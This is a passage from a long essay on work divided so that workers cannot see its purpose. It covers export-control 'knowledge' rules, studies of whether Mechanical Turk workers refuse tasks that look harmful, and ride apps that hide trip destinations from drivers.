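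BIS also warns firms, "Do not self-blind." For example, a company must not tell its sales staff to stop customers from discussing the end use. Enforcement officials would usually treat a policy of avoiding bad news as making an offence worse.

### How much a small supplier can find out

SCOPE would have had some trouble under these rules if they had applied to it, because the redirected delivery and the erased drawings were odd enough to justify a question. But Tahir's stated purpose matched the factory's normal business, and the metal was not a controlled material. If SCOPE had asked Tahir or Tinner, they would almost certainly have given the same story.

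SCOPE would have done better to ask something it could check independently, such as which oil company would install the parts. A phone call to that company would have taken little effort. Tahir might have invented a contact or arranged for someone to answer the phone, but he would have had to involve more people in the lie. It seems fair to expect a firm with 30 staff and a contract worth 13 million ringgit to make this check, but not to discover a network that spanned Europe, Turkey and Dubai.

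Walter Somers did roughly what the American guidance recommends, eight years before the "high probability" standard entered the US export rules. The firm noticed that its customer was evasive, reported its concerns and offered to give up the work, but was wrongly told it needed no export licence. Ridley nevertheless told Parliament that any firm which believed its product might have a military application should apply for one. That is reasonable advice for a firm that hasn't asked, but it was little help to Walter Somers, which had already done so.

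Firms also have trouble combining what their employees notice. At a factory like SCOPE, a machinist might see a drawing disappear while a shipping clerk sees the address change, and each event has an innocent explanation. BIS warns that what one employee knows may count as the company's knowledge, so managers need a way for staff to report what they notice. Export Law Blog has questioned whether this can apply to every employee, since the definition of knowledge does not specify when a company knows something. The BIS guidance is meant to keep firms from breaking the law, and it does not give a machinist who is worried about the end use a right to an answer.

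The red flags have also become harder to use. Many of the earlier ones describe things a salesperson could notice while handling an order. Several newer ones deal with advanced computer chips or require research into the customer. One covers new customers that share senior managers with a company on a US restricted list, and another includes a method for chip factories to estimate whether a product has more than 50 billion transistors. A machine shop that sells abroad twice a year probably can't hire specialists for this, as a large chip company can, although the chip rules may never apply to it.

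The last item on the list applies when an exporter knows that a foreign company in the deal has one or more owners on certain restricted lists. The exporter must then find out how much those owners hold or, if it cannot, obtain a licence where the rules require one. BIS introduced this requirement in September 2025 and then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

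### Western parts in drones, and the case for sharing records

These controls have not kept Western parts out of Russian and Iranian weapons. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said in October 2025 that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had used in one night's attack contained more than 100,000 foreign-made components, including some from American, British, German and Japanese companies. Earlier that year, US prosecutors charged two Iranian men and their company with a scheme to obtain American parts for Iranian military drones, allegedly using front companies.

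Zelensky's total is weak evidence of what the manufacturers knew. Many of the parts are common electronics, and a chip maker may sell millions of them to distributors, who resell them to other distributors. Some could have left the factory before the buyer had any military plans for them. But the authorities have publicised the problem since 2022, so it is harder for a distributor to treat a sudden large order from an unknown trading company as routine.

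Governments can give suppliers information that the suppliers could not find on their own. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Avoid Export Diversion to Russia with Enhanced Screening* describes letters in which US officials name foreign companies that aren't on any public screening list but have sent goods to worrying destinations or helped with such deals. Officials may write to a firm even if it has never dealt with the companies named. The firm can then check any order from those companies for red flags. The letters help against intermediaries that officials have already identified, but a buyer can set up a new company that officials don't yet know about.

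Gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, face a similar problem. Many compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria before accepting it, but each company sees only its own orders, so a purchase split between several suppliers might look harmless to all of them. Shared screening would let participating companies check for worrying combinations across their orders, perhaps through a neutral body that uses encryption to keep customers' designs secret from rivals. The scheme would miss orders placed with companies that had not joined, and could wrongly flag researchers who use several suppliers because of price or delivery time. Somebody would also have to be responsible for examining the matches. In 1988, nobody at the trade department compared the letters that both English firms had sent it within about two months of each other.

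## Microtask markets and the first warnings, 2005 to 2010

Before 2005, Amazon's website had many duplicate product pages, and its engineers had given up on using artificial intelligence to find them. The company instead built a website where people compared product pages on their own computers and earned a small sum per product checked, as Irani explains in *Microworking the Crowd*. In 2005 Amazon opened the system to other businesses as Mechanical Turk, named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Amazon has said the service had more than 500,000 workers, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

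Most requesters on Mechanical Turk had no reason to explain what their tasks were for, whereas Iraq's buyers had divided their orders to keep suppliers ignorant. Workers on the site could still end up knowing as little as the machinists in Malaysia. In *Ubiquitous Human Computing* (2008), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned that people might help with projects they would have turned down if they had known the purpose.

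### How a task reached a worker and came back

A requester wrote the instructions, set a price and a time limit, and supplied the material, such as 10,000 photographs. Software could turn each photograph into a separate task. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, a timer started when a worker accepted a task, and the site offered her a similar task after she submitted her answer. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the work. Irani notes that a requester who refused to pay still owned the answers.

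Workers could send the requester a question, but they often got no personal reply. Dahn Tamir, who posted many tasks, told Irani that the time spent looking at an email cost more than the worker's pay. If a manager earns $30 an hour, a minute of reading costs 50 cents, as much as fifty one-cent tasks. Workers had their own forum, Turker Nation, but Amazon told them not to share a task's contents with anyone except the requester, or with Amazon to report abuse.

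Requesters also needed a cheap way to check the answers. Many gave the same task to several workers and treated the most common answer as the truth. If four workers counted six people in a photograph and one counted nine, the software would record six, and the worker who counted nine might not be paid. This made it hard to sabotage a job. A worker who disliked the look of a task and deliberately answered wrongly would probably be outvoted and go unpaid, unless most of the others working on the same photograph did the same.

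Software then combined the accepted answers, so the finished job might exist only on the requester's computer. A program could also hire the workers. *Programming with Human Computation* (Little, 2011) describes one that paid workers to guess the words in a nearly illegible note and paid others to vote on the guesses. The process got 90% of the words right.

### Thirty small jobs to shorten one paragraph

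A job like editing, which has no single right answer, is harder to divide. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built Soylent, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent text to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or correction. They found that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. One worker who was asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes inserted a single character, and another who was asked to reword a phrase replaced one adjective with ten.

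They solved this by dividing the work into three stages, which they called Find, Fix and Verify. Suppose a writer selects a long paragraph and presses the button to shorten it. In the Find stage, ten workers each read the paragraph and mark passages that could be shorter. The software keeps any passage that at least two of them marked.

In the Fix stage, five workers see the paragraph with one of those passages highlighted. They can edit only that passage, and they also say whether the writer could cut it completely. The software gives any other marked passage to workers as a separate task.

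In the Verify stage, five workers who did no rewriting see the suggested versions with the changes marked. They flag versions that contain mistakes or change the meaning, and the software removes any that a majority flags. It then combines the remaining edits, and the writer uses a slider to choose how short the paragraph should be.

A paragraph with two wordy passages could therefore need thirty pieces of work: ten to find the passages, ten to rewrite them and ten to check the results. Bernstein and colleagues paid eight cents for each finding task, five for each rewrite and four for each check, and the average paragraph cost $1.41.

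The workers in the first two stages could read the whole paragraph, but they didn't know who had written it or what came before and after it. A paragraph about pensions from a fraudulent brochure could look much like one from an honest brochure, and a worker checking three versions of one sentence would have even less context.

Dividing the work also caused mistakes. In one technical sentence, two workers who could not see each other's edits each shortened one of two matching phrases. One removed the words in brackets and the other removed the main phrase, so the two halves of the sentence no longer matched.

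### Ordinary reasons for saying little

Bernstein and colleagues divided the editing to get better results, and the workers' limited view was a side effect. Requesters also had reasons to leave out a task's purpose. One was cost because, as Little points out, requesters pay workers to read the instructions as well as to do the task. A twenty-second explanation triples the time needed for a one-cent task that takes ten seconds. Another reason was trade secrecy. Zittrain reported in *Work the new digital sweatshops* (2009) that many services asked workers not to reveal even that they had worked for a particular firm.

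Researchers may also hide a task's purpose because knowing it would change people's answers. When Bernstein and colleagues tested whether office staff and students could write clear instructions for crowdworkers, they showed each person an example of a text before and after editing. They didn't describe the task, because people might have copied the researchers' wording. This is a good reason to withhold the purpose until people have answered, but it doesn't justify withholding it after that.

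Privacy is probably the best reason for dividing a job, because the division protects somebody. During an internship at Xerox, Little worked on a way for crowdworkers to type up handwritten medical forms without learning whose forms they were. Workers first drew rectangles on a blank form where the handwriting would go, and others labeled each rectangle, for example "Zip Code". The software then cut the completed forms along the rectangles and showed each worker one piece of handwriting with its label. A worker might see the word "HIV" but not the patient's name. The software accepted an answer only after two workers had typed exactly the same thing.

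Little tried this on 30 real insurance claim forms. The workers found 61 of the 64 fields he was interested in and, as far as he could tell, typed most of the handwriting correctly. He had removed names and telephone numbers beforehand because he wasn't ready to test the privacy protection, so the trial shows that people can type up a form in pieces, but not whether they could work out whose it was. A worker who typed many pieces from one small clinic might recognise a neighbour.

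The method had the same weakness as the divided editing. Some people had written "same" in a box to refer to an answer elsewhere on the form, and a worker who saw only that box couldn't tell which answer they meant. One person's year of birth came out as 1957 in one place and 1952 in another, which anybody with the whole form would have noticed.

Commercial firms were interested too. Stanford FSI's *Jonathan Zittrain on minds for sale* describes a company called Microtask that divided sensitive scanned documents into two-second tasks. But protecting patients doesn't require hiding the purpose of the work. Little's first group of workers saw an entire blank claim form, which showed them that the job involved medical insurance but revealed nothing about any patient. He could have told the typists that the job involved medical insurance too.

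### Games and passwords that were also work

Some people did microtasks without knowing they were working. In the ESP Game, which the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, players looked at a picture and typed words that described it. When a player's word matched an anonymous partner's, both scored points and the picture got a label. The points were worth nothing, but according to Zittrain, players produced more than 10 million labels within a few months, and many played for 40 hours a week. Google licensed the game to improve its image search. Big Think's *Is Your Mind for Sale?* reports that Google closed its version in 2011.

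Von Ahn also created reCAPTCHA, which added a second job to an existing security test. In a captcha, a website visitor types a distorted word to prove that they are not a program. reCAPTCHA showed two words in random order. One was the test, and the other was a word that software had failed to read in a scanned book. Visitors couldn't tell which was which, so they had to make an honest attempt at both. Some visitors and players must have known about the extra work, since von Ahn described it in public, but they could do it without knowing.

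Spammers used the same idea. They set up sites offering free pornography and asked each visitor to solve a captcha first. The captcha came from an unrelated website where the spammer wanted to post a comment, and the visitor's answer let the spammer post it. A person typing a word had no way of telling whether they were helping to preserve an old book or helping a spammer.

### Zittrain's argument about moral judgement

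Zittrain worried about several aspects of this kind of work, including constant monitoring and the loss of any feeling of belonging to a team. His most distinctive point was that workers could lose the chance to judge the "moral valence" of what they did, meaning whether it was good or bad. Somebody offered a job at a tobacco company can decide whether to take it. Even a conscript, who has no choice, usually has some signs of what his work does, while a worker doing a microtask may have none.

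Zittrain thought hidden work such as the ESP Game raised a further problem, because people who don't know they are working can't choose which goals they serve. He contrasted them with defence lawyers, who may have to represent a guilty client but chose their profession and can say that the legal system depends on their loyalty to clients. A player whose labels help a group she finds repugnant never made a comparable choice. His proposed remedies included disclosure and a way to opt out.

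Eric Goldman, a law professor, heard Zittrain speak and thought he was stretching the word "work". *Zittrain on the Dark Sides of Crowdsourcing* argues that most transactions bring one side some benefit that the other doesn't know about. The players enjoyed the game, and Google got its labels. This fairly answers a complaint that the players should have been paid, but it is less convincing about the spammers' visitors, who got the pictures they came for but might still have objected to helping a spammer.

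Goldman found the argument strongest where a repressive government or a spammer gets people to do harmful work without their knowledge. But he also pointed out that some people need money so badly that they will do a job whatever it is for. Disclosure might change nothing for them. Other workers might want to know what a job is for even if they don't intend to refuse it. Elisabeth Oppenheimer's *Life in a clickshop* (2010), written for a project in Zittrain's law class, reported a small survey on Mechanical Turk in which a majority, though not an overwhelming one, liked knowing what a project was for.

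### Matching protesters' faces for $17,000

In June 2009 many Iranians protested against the result of a presidential election. That December, Zittrain suggested in *Newsweek* that Iran's leaders could use Mechanical Turk to compare photographs of demonstrators with the faces of the country's 72 million citizens. He estimated this would cost $17,000 per protester. According to *The sinister powers of crowdsourcing* (Campbell, 2009), each worker would see a photograph of a protest, or just the faces from it, next to five pictures from the national identity-card database, and would say whether any of them matched. Zittrain imagined people in India or the United States doing this on their lunch break, with "no idea of the implications of what they are doing".

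Zittrain offered this as a hypothetical example and didn't claim that Iran had tried it. Campbell reports that an Iranian website was openly offering rewards for identifying protesters. A government would need to disguise the task only from people who would otherwise refuse to do it.

Zittrain's price depends on how many faces a worker checks for each payment. Paying $17,000 to check 72 million faces comes to about 0.024 cents a face. Mechanical Turk tasks paid at least one cent, so at that price a worker would have to compare the protester with about 42 faces per one-cent task. The search would take 1.7 million such tasks. If each took 30 seconds, workers would earn about $1.20 an hour and spend about 14,000 hours in total.

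The version with five pictures is much more expensive. It needs 14.4 million tasks, which would cost $144,000 at one cent each. Campbell reports that workers would get a few cents per task, and at three cents the total would be $432,000.

Zittrain's figure also excludes the cost of checking. Having three workers look at every set of faces would raise the cost from $17,000 to $51,000, before Amazon's fees. People make mistakes when they compare strangers' faces, and if workers wrongly reported a match for one face in a thousand, they would produce 72,000 false matches. Having different workers recheck these matches would cost only about $17 more, and would leave 72 false matches if the mistakes were unrelated. They probably wouldn't be, because a close lookalike of the protester could fool nearly everybody. False matches might not deter a government that was willing to arrest the wrong people.

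Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The 72 million people included children, and officials could usually have sorted the pictures by sex and approximate age before paying anyone. They could also have stopped once they found a match, which would halve the search on average. All these calculations assume that the protester's face is clear enough to recognise and that the database has a good picture of every citizen. Iran would also have needed an account with an American company, perhaps through an intermediary.

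The scheme might have been affordable for finding a few protest leaders, but even at Zittrain's price, identifying a thousand people separately would have cost $17 million. His moral point holds even if that price isn't exact, provided the workers see cropped faces and not a crowd with banners.

Steve Kelman, who heard Zittrain give a talk at Harvard, was less alarmed. In *The dark side of crowdsourcing?* (2010), he replied that people could also work on a small part of a harmful chemical without crowdsourcing. The Malaysian centrifuge parts are an example of his point. But a task market makes the purpose of some jobs much easier to hide. A government that wanted 14,000 hours of face-matching done in an office would have to hire people who would sit together and talk.

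Little agreed that hidden purposes were a real problem, but thought they existed in ordinary companies too. He suggested that task markets would leave a longer digital trail, and that crowdworkers might help search it for suspicious patterns. That could help an investigator with access to the records, but a worker would still see only the faces assigned to her.

Software has since made the human matching unnecessary. In a later post on the blog where Oppenheimer had discussed the Iran example, Zittrain noted that a developer could collect photographs from Facebook and identify the people in them with a well-trained program. People had to label faces to train such programs, but a government that has one no longer needs to recruit thousands of strangers to compare photographs, or worry that some of them will recognise a protest.

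## Experiments on purpose and refusal among crowdworkers, 2010 to 2015

In his warning, Zittrain assumed that some people would turn down harmful work if they knew what it was for. Mechanical Turk made this easy to study because a researcher could post tasks like any other requester and give different workers different information. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested how workers respond when told that a job serves a good cause. Other researchers offered jobs that looked dishonest and counted how many people went through with them.

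### Labelling the same cells for different reasons

Chandler and Kapelner recruited 2,471 workers, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, for what looked like an ordinary labelling job. Each worker had to watch a three-minute video, pass a quiz and then click on the centre of each of the 90 cells in a picture. Each picture took about five minutes. The first paid ten cents, the next nine, and so on down to two cents, and workers could stop after any picture and collect their money.

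The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three versions. In the cancer version, the narrator thanked the workers and explained that medical researchers had more images than they could label and needed help finding tumour cells. In the no-reason version, the narrator called the cells "objects of interest" and didn't explain why they needed marking. In the discard version, workers also heard no reason, and were warned that the requester was testing its system and would pay them but not save their labels.

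| | Cancer research | No reason | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one picture | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Out of every hundred workers, four or five more took part when they heard about cancer research than when they heard nothing. Hearing about the research had a bigger effect on how long people kept going, raising the share who labelled at least five pictures by 8.5 percentage points, or about 23%. Accuracy rose slightly, but this could easily be due to chance, even though a quiz question had reminded this group that scientists were depending on them.

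Workers who knew that nobody would keep their labels were clearly less accurate than workers who had heard no reason for the task, but about as many of them labelled five pictures or more. They may have been careless only because they expected nobody to check. In a survey afterwards, the two groups did not differ significantly in how meaningful they rated the task. Nearly three-quarters of the discard group labelled at least one picture, so many people on the site would evidently do a pointless job for the pay, though not necessarily a harmful one.

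These effects are far smaller than the ninefold speed-up that Feynman reported after his lecture at Los Alamos. But his operators worked together for months, and Chandler and Kapelner warn that their results do not easily extend to long-term jobs. The workers they told about the purpose also got thanks and praise, so the measured effect may not come from purpose alone. Some workers who heard no reason guessed one. "I assumed the 'objects' were cells," one of them wrote. Such guesses would make the measured effect of hearing the purpose smaller than the true one.

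Chandler and Kapelner expected workers in India to care less about the purpose, because an earlier survey found that 27% of Indian workers relied on the site as their main income, compared with 14% of Americans. They found no significant difference between the countries. This is some evidence against the idea that people who need the money are indifferent to what a job is for, but the experiment was too small to measure the effect on participation reliably within each country.

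The stated purpose was also false. The researchers posted the job under an alias and made the pictures in Photoshop by pasting the same clusters of cells onto different backgrounds, so the labels could not have helped anyone find a tumour. The experiment measured the effect of believing in a good purpose, and a requester who wanted to hide the real purpose could get the same benefit by inventing a good one. A cover story like the one about safer crossings for children might attract more workers as well as discourage questions.

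### Copying the details of a payment card

In *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014) tested whether someone could hire crowdworkers to attack another requester's task. They posted two tasks under different names, each paying five cents. Workers who accepted the first task followed a link to the second, which asked them to type the text in a picture. The researchers owned both tasks, so no one was harmed. A total of 1,140 workers took part, with at least 140 in each version.

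In the harmless version, workers only had to do the second task, come back and click a button marked "done", and 73.8% returned. In two other versions, the picture showed a payment card, and the first task asked workers to bring back its details. When the card was obviously fake, with a number beginning 01234 and the name "Card Holder", 62.1% returned with the details. When the picture was a photograph of a real-looking card, only 32.8% did.

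The other 67.2% did not necessarily refuse on principle, since more than a quarter of the workers failed to return from the harmless version, where they had nothing to object to. People on Mechanical Turk often abandon tasks, and about a quarter of Chandler and Kapelner's workers also started without finishing a picture.

The two cards give a better comparison because both versions asked workers to do the same thing, so people who got bored or lost the link should have turned up in both groups. The return rates differed by 29 percentage points, which is a reasonable rough estimate of the share of workers who stopped because the card looked real. The estimate might be slightly low, since even the fake card may have put some people off. The fake card's return rate was not significantly different from the 73.8%, but it was significantly lower than the 78% for a similar task with handwriting.

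Lasecki and colleagues calculated the return rate from the workers who had completed the second task, so anyone who saw the card and closed the page without typing would not have counted as a refusal.

The researchers say their results don't show why workers refused. Some presumably thought it was wrong to pass on a stranger's card number. Others may have feared losing their account, suspected a trap, or decided that five cents wasn't worth the risk. Still, unlike Milgram's volunteers, these workers had no experimenter in the room urging them to continue, and leaving cost them only five cents.

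The reasons would make little difference to the owner of a real card, because a thief needs only one person to copy the number. About a third of the workers who typed it out were willing to hand it over.

### Typing the wrong word

In another part of the study, the first task told workers what to type in the second. The picture showed the word "fun", handwritten so unclearly that it could also be read as "gun" or "sun". Workers who got no instructions most often guessed "gun". When the first task told workers to type "sun", that became the most common answer, and 75.0% of the workers returned, about the same as in the harmless version.

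The researchers then used a clearly written word, "length", and again told workers to type "sun". Significantly fewer workers returned. Of those who saw the word, 28% typed "sun" and the rest typed "length".

Some workers who typed the right word may have been protecting their pay, because the second requester could reject a wrong answer. Even so, in a task that accepts the most common answer, "length" would have won easily when the word was clear, but the attacker's answer would have won when it was unclear. Some of the attacker's votes would have come from workers who had little reason to think the answer was wrong.

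Those workers were unwitting participants, but they had reason to be suspicious because one requester was telling them how to answer another requester's question. The instruction did not reduce the return rate, perhaps because "sun" looked like a helpful hint.

Together, the card and handwriting studies suggest that many workers drop out when they can see that a task is harmful, but few do when they cannot. Both studies used small sums and brief tasks on a single platform. They also changed both what workers saw and what they could infer about the purpose, so they don't show how people would react to learning that an ordinary-looking picture had an objectionable use.

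Lasecki and colleagues suggested several defences, including dividing sensitive material so that no worker sees enough of it to misuse, as Little had done with medical forms. A worker who sees only four digits of a card number cannot steal the card, but also cannot tell that the requester is stealing it, so dividing the number would remove the warning that made other workers stop. The researchers also proposed asking reliable workers to report suspicious tasks, which works only if those workers see enough to be suspicious.

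### Offering more money

*The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015) again found that roughly a third of workers would pass on potentially sensitive information from another task, and that raising the payment could double that share. Two-thirds is about the return rate for the obviously fake card in the earlier study, so higher pay could apparently cancel most of the effect of the card looking real. This makes it more likely that some of the people who stopped in 2014 were weighing a risk against five cents, although people can also set aside a moral objection for more money.

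In *It's All About The Benjamins*, Egelman, Christin and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to download a program and run it for an hour, without saying what it did or what it was for. The program was harmless, but workers couldn't know that. It could have damaged their computers or added them to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that someone can use to attack others.

According to *It's all about the Benjamins*, 22% of the people who viewed the task ran the program for one cent, and only 43% did so for a dollar. The researchers raised the payment each week, so the later groups may have differed in other ways. Running an unknown program looks dangerous, unlike drawing boxes on photographs, and hiding a job's purpose doesn't make people willing to do something that looks dangerous.

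Christopher Harris, a researcher at the University of Iowa, had already discussed in *Dirty Deeds Done Dirt Cheap* (2011) how people could use crowdsourcing to get around ethical standards for personal or professional gain. He noted that the workers might or might not know about this aim. A later experiment involved workers who had good reason to know about it.

### Logging in to somebody else's email

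Harris and Srinivasan (2012), in *Crowdsourcing and Ethics*, first surveyed 214 Mechanical Turk workers. Of these, 77% agreed that breaking into another person's email account was unethical, and 69% said they would not violate their own ethics at any price, even if nobody could catch them.

The researchers then hired 120 different workers for what they described as an urgent favour, helping to write an email for a friend. Half came from Mechanical Turk and half from two freelance sites, oDesk and Elance, where clients could identify the people they hired. Each worker had to log in to a stranger's account and send a message of at least 50 words in that person's name. The researchers supplied the address and a few possible passwords, which was a fairly clear sign that the owner had not agreed. They had created all the accounts and filled them with invented correspondence.

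Workers could expect to earn two, four or six dollars, including a likely bonus. At two dollars, 45% logged in to the account. At four dollars, 77.5% did, and at six dollars, all 40 workers did. Most of those who logged in also sent the message, although the chapter's tables give slightly different counts.

Another 60 workers were given a harmless job for comparison, writing only the text of an email, and all of them did it at every level of pay. This makes the refusals at two dollars more convincing than the missing workers in the card experiment, though some who refused may just have wanted more money for the extra work of logging in.

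Harris and Srinivasan counted only people who had accepted the job, not those who read the advertisement and moved on, and many of the freelancers they approached never replied. The result at six dollars therefore doesn't show that everyone would break into an account for enough money. The survey and the experiment also involved different people, so the results cannot show that the same workers condemned breaking into accounts and then did it. Some workers may have guessed that it was a test. Even so, about three-quarters of the 120 logged in, which suggests that a survey of what workers say they would refuse is a poor guide to how many people a requester could hire to do the work.

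Harris and Srinivasan asked some workers to send a message that seemed likely to help the owner or the recipient, and others to send one that seemed likely to hurt them. They expected more people to agree to send the helpful message, but found no significant difference. They also found no significant difference between the Mechanical Turk workers, whom a requester knew only by a code, and the freelancers. With 60 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect.

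Three workers wrote to the recipient soon after finishing the job to confess or apologise, and a fourth used a personal account to send a warning. They earned nothing for this, and boredom does not easily explain it either. They could do it because they had seen the message and had the recipient's address, unlike a labeller with a batch of street photographs.

### Newer studies and a missing experiment

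As of December 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated these experiments, and no one seems to have run the most direct test of Zittrain's concern. That test would give all workers the same harmless-looking task, such as drawing boxes round people in photographs, and truthfully tell some of them that it had an end use many people would object to. Chandler and Kapelner changed what workers heard about the purpose, but only to something appealing. In the card experiment, the picture itself revealed the harm.

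Later studies have examined whether workers want to know more. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports that nearly half of surveyed workers wanted more information about how others would use their labels. The sample was the first 207 US workers to see the survey, so it probably overrepresented Mechanical Turk's most active users. Jun, Arian and Reinecke (2018) found that 40% of participants in paid experiments on the site chose to learn about the research afterwards. That choice is better evidence of interest than a survey answer, though people may be more curious about a psychology experiment than about a client's software. Neither result shows that the information would have made anyone turn down the work.

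*Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports interviews with crowdworkers who handle harmful material to make AI systems safer. They wanted to be able to stop or skip parts of a task, but felt locked in once they had started. Both workers and some task designers supported partial payment for anyone who leaves early. Some workers who finished the job in the experiments with cards and email accounts may also have felt locked in, so finishing doesn't prove that they approved of the task, just as leaving doesn't prove a moral objection.

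Outside the experiments, workers have continued to take dishonest jobs. *Bad Job*, a study by Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino for the US Federal Trade Commission, monitored three small microtask platforms for about a month in early 2020. It found 2,609 sets of tasks, more than half of them apparently meant to manipulate search results. In total, workers completed about 93,000 tasks for roughly $13,000, or 14 cents each. Of the 183 sets that asked for written reviews, only six explicitly told workers to disclose that the reviews were paid for.

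These totals show that the work was done, but not how many people saw it and declined. They also provide little information about Mechanical Turk. Earlier researchers had found that the share of abusive tasks there fell from 41% in 2010 to 12% in 2011, and had estimated the share at 70% to 95% on four smaller American sites. Workers who object to such jobs may just use a different site.

Paid reviewers can usually work out what they are helping with. But Yeung and colleagues also found jobs that workers could do without knowing who gained from them, such as marking an email as "not spam" or adding a product to a shopping basket on Amazon.

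## Ride and delivery apps that hide the destination, 2012 to 2026

Drivers for ride and delivery apps see more of a job than someone paid to mark an email as "not spam", because they meet the passenger or collect the parcel and go to both addresses. For years, though, Uber did not tell most drivers the destination until they had accepted the trip. Its reasons were commercial and had little to do with hiding what a trip was for. Fraudsters have since used the same apps to send drivers to collect money from their victims, and those drivers can know both addresses without knowing the purpose of the trip.

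### From the request to the pick-up

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016) describes how the Uber app worked for American drivers in 2015. When a request appeared on the phone, the driver had about 15 seconds to accept or reject it without seeing the destination or the fare. Uber expected drivers to accept a high share of requests (such as 80% or 90%) and to cancel very few afterwards (no more than 5% in San Francisco, for instance). Drivers who cancelled unprofitable trips risked "deactivation", meaning suspension or permanent removal.

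The study drew on about 1,350 items, mostly from driver forums, and on interviews with seven drivers. People who post there may be unhappier than most drivers, but that doesn't affect what the screen showed.

Uber drivers in Britain accepted requests without knowing the destination, according to the Court of Appeal's *Uber BV v Aslam* (2018). They learned it only after collecting the passenger, either from the passenger or from the app when they pressed "Start Trip". Uber strongly discouraged them from asking earlier. A driver who didn't want to make the trip would therefore have had to turn out a passenger who was already in the car. The UK Supreme Court noted that Uber also logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined or cancelled too many requests, and said this amounted to a penalty.

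Many American drivers now see much more in a trip offer, including an estimated fare and the pick-up and drop-off locations, according to Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025). Uber introduced this in some US cities in 2021 and planned to extend it to more in 2025. Drivers may also have less time to decide than before, since a post on the driver blog The Rideshare Guy, *Does Your Uber Acceptance Rate Really Matter?*, puts it at 8 to 10 seconds. The blog describes a driver in Mississippi who has set the app to accept every request automatically, so he has a perfect acceptance rate but makes no use of the extra information.

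The effect of declining a request depends on its type. Uber's *Get More Trip Options with Trip Radar* (2024) explains that the app shows some requests to several drivers at once, and that drivers can ignore these without penalty. An "exclusive" request goes to one driver, and declining it lowers her acceptance rate. Uber's *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates*, a page for Mexico, says the rate covers the last 100 exclusive requests, and that letting one expire counts as declining it. A driver with a low rate can lose her status in the company's rewards scheme and may become ineligible for other bonuses.

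The delivery company DoorDash gives its drivers longer to decide, 50 seconds, according to its *How to Accept an Offer*. A policy that DoorDash filed in Colorado says the offer shows the pickup and drop-off locations, the estimated time and the minimum pay. The final pay may be higher, so a driver can't always tell a good offer from a poor one. She is free to decline, but declining can reduce her chance of seeing the highest-paying orders, because DoorDash's *Dasher Rewards Program* favors drivers with high acceptance rates and good ratings.

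### Short trips, poor districts and the way home

Platforms have a reasonable case for hiding destinations. If drivers can see them, a passenger who wants to go half a mile, or to a district that drivers dislike, may wait much longer or get no car. Rosenblat and Stark, who were critical of Uber, accepted that hiding the destination could prevent this kind of discrimination.

Drivers replied that they bore the cost. Jason, a driver in Raleigh, North Carolina, told Rosenblat and Stark that he might drive 15 minutes to take someone half a mile. The minimum fare in Savannah, Georgia, was $5 at the time. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, leaving the driver at most $3.20 before petrol. Another driver, Ron, didn't want to spend three hours of a weekday afternoon taking a passenger to New York's JFK airport for $40, or about $13 an hour before expenses.

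Drivers also need to know the destination to account for the trip back. A driver licensed only in New Jersey can drop off a passenger in New York but can't pick one up there, so she may have to return with an empty car and pay the tolls herself. If she can't see the destination, she also can't judge whether she would feel safe going to a remote address late at night.

These two arguments are hard to reconcile because a driver can refuse the same trip for a good or a bad reason. Uber's current American rules let drivers decline any trip but forbid them to avoid a neighbourhood because of the people or businesses there. A driver who declines a trip across town could be avoiding traffic or avoiding the people who live there, and the company records only that she declined. Hiding the destination prevents both kinds of refusal, and it gets drivers to make unprofitable trips that Uber would otherwise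 have to pay them more to accept.

### What happened when California drivers could see

On 3 December 2019 Uber began showing California drivers the destination and estimated fare before they accepted a trip. Uber's *Keeping you in the driver's seat* said that all drivers in the state would see this information by mid-January 2020, and that declining trips would no longer affect their status in the rewards scheme. Vice's *Uber Gave Its 'Independent' Drivers Some Freedom* dates the full roll-out to July 2020, but that date also covers a feature that let drivers set their own prices.

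Uber said that a third of drivers used their new freedom to decline more than 80% of requests, and that about a fifth of would-be passengers could not find a ride, seven times the earlier share. Verdict took these figures from the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) also reported that pick-up times had risen by 56%, which would turn a five-minute wait into nearly eight.

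Uber kept the feature but, from 18 May 2021, showed the details only to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests, counting cancellations as refusals. A driver who had accepted two of the last ten would have to take at least three trips without knowing the destinations before she could see them again. Uber had used a similar rule in New Zealand in 2019, when it showed a trip's duration and direction only to drivers with a high status and an 85% acceptance rate. In California, Uber still showed drivers the details of food deliveries regardless of their acceptance rate.

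The change angered drivers. Uber had promoted the feature during a political campaign the year before, and Tonje Ettesvoll, a San Diego driver, said that people who had supported the company now felt "completely deceived". Hiltzik (2021), in *Uber reneges on the 'flexibility' it gave drivers*, also reported Uber's explanation that drivers' refusals were making passengers wait longer and cancel.

California is a poor natural experiment for the effect of showing destinations because too many things changed at once. Drivers could see destinations, refuse trips without losing status and set their own prices, while passengers saw an estimated fare range instead of a single price. Uber linked a 117% rise in passenger cancellations to the pricing changes. It said that when passengers were matched with a driver who charged above the normal rate, 80% turned down the higher fare and didn't request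 another ride.

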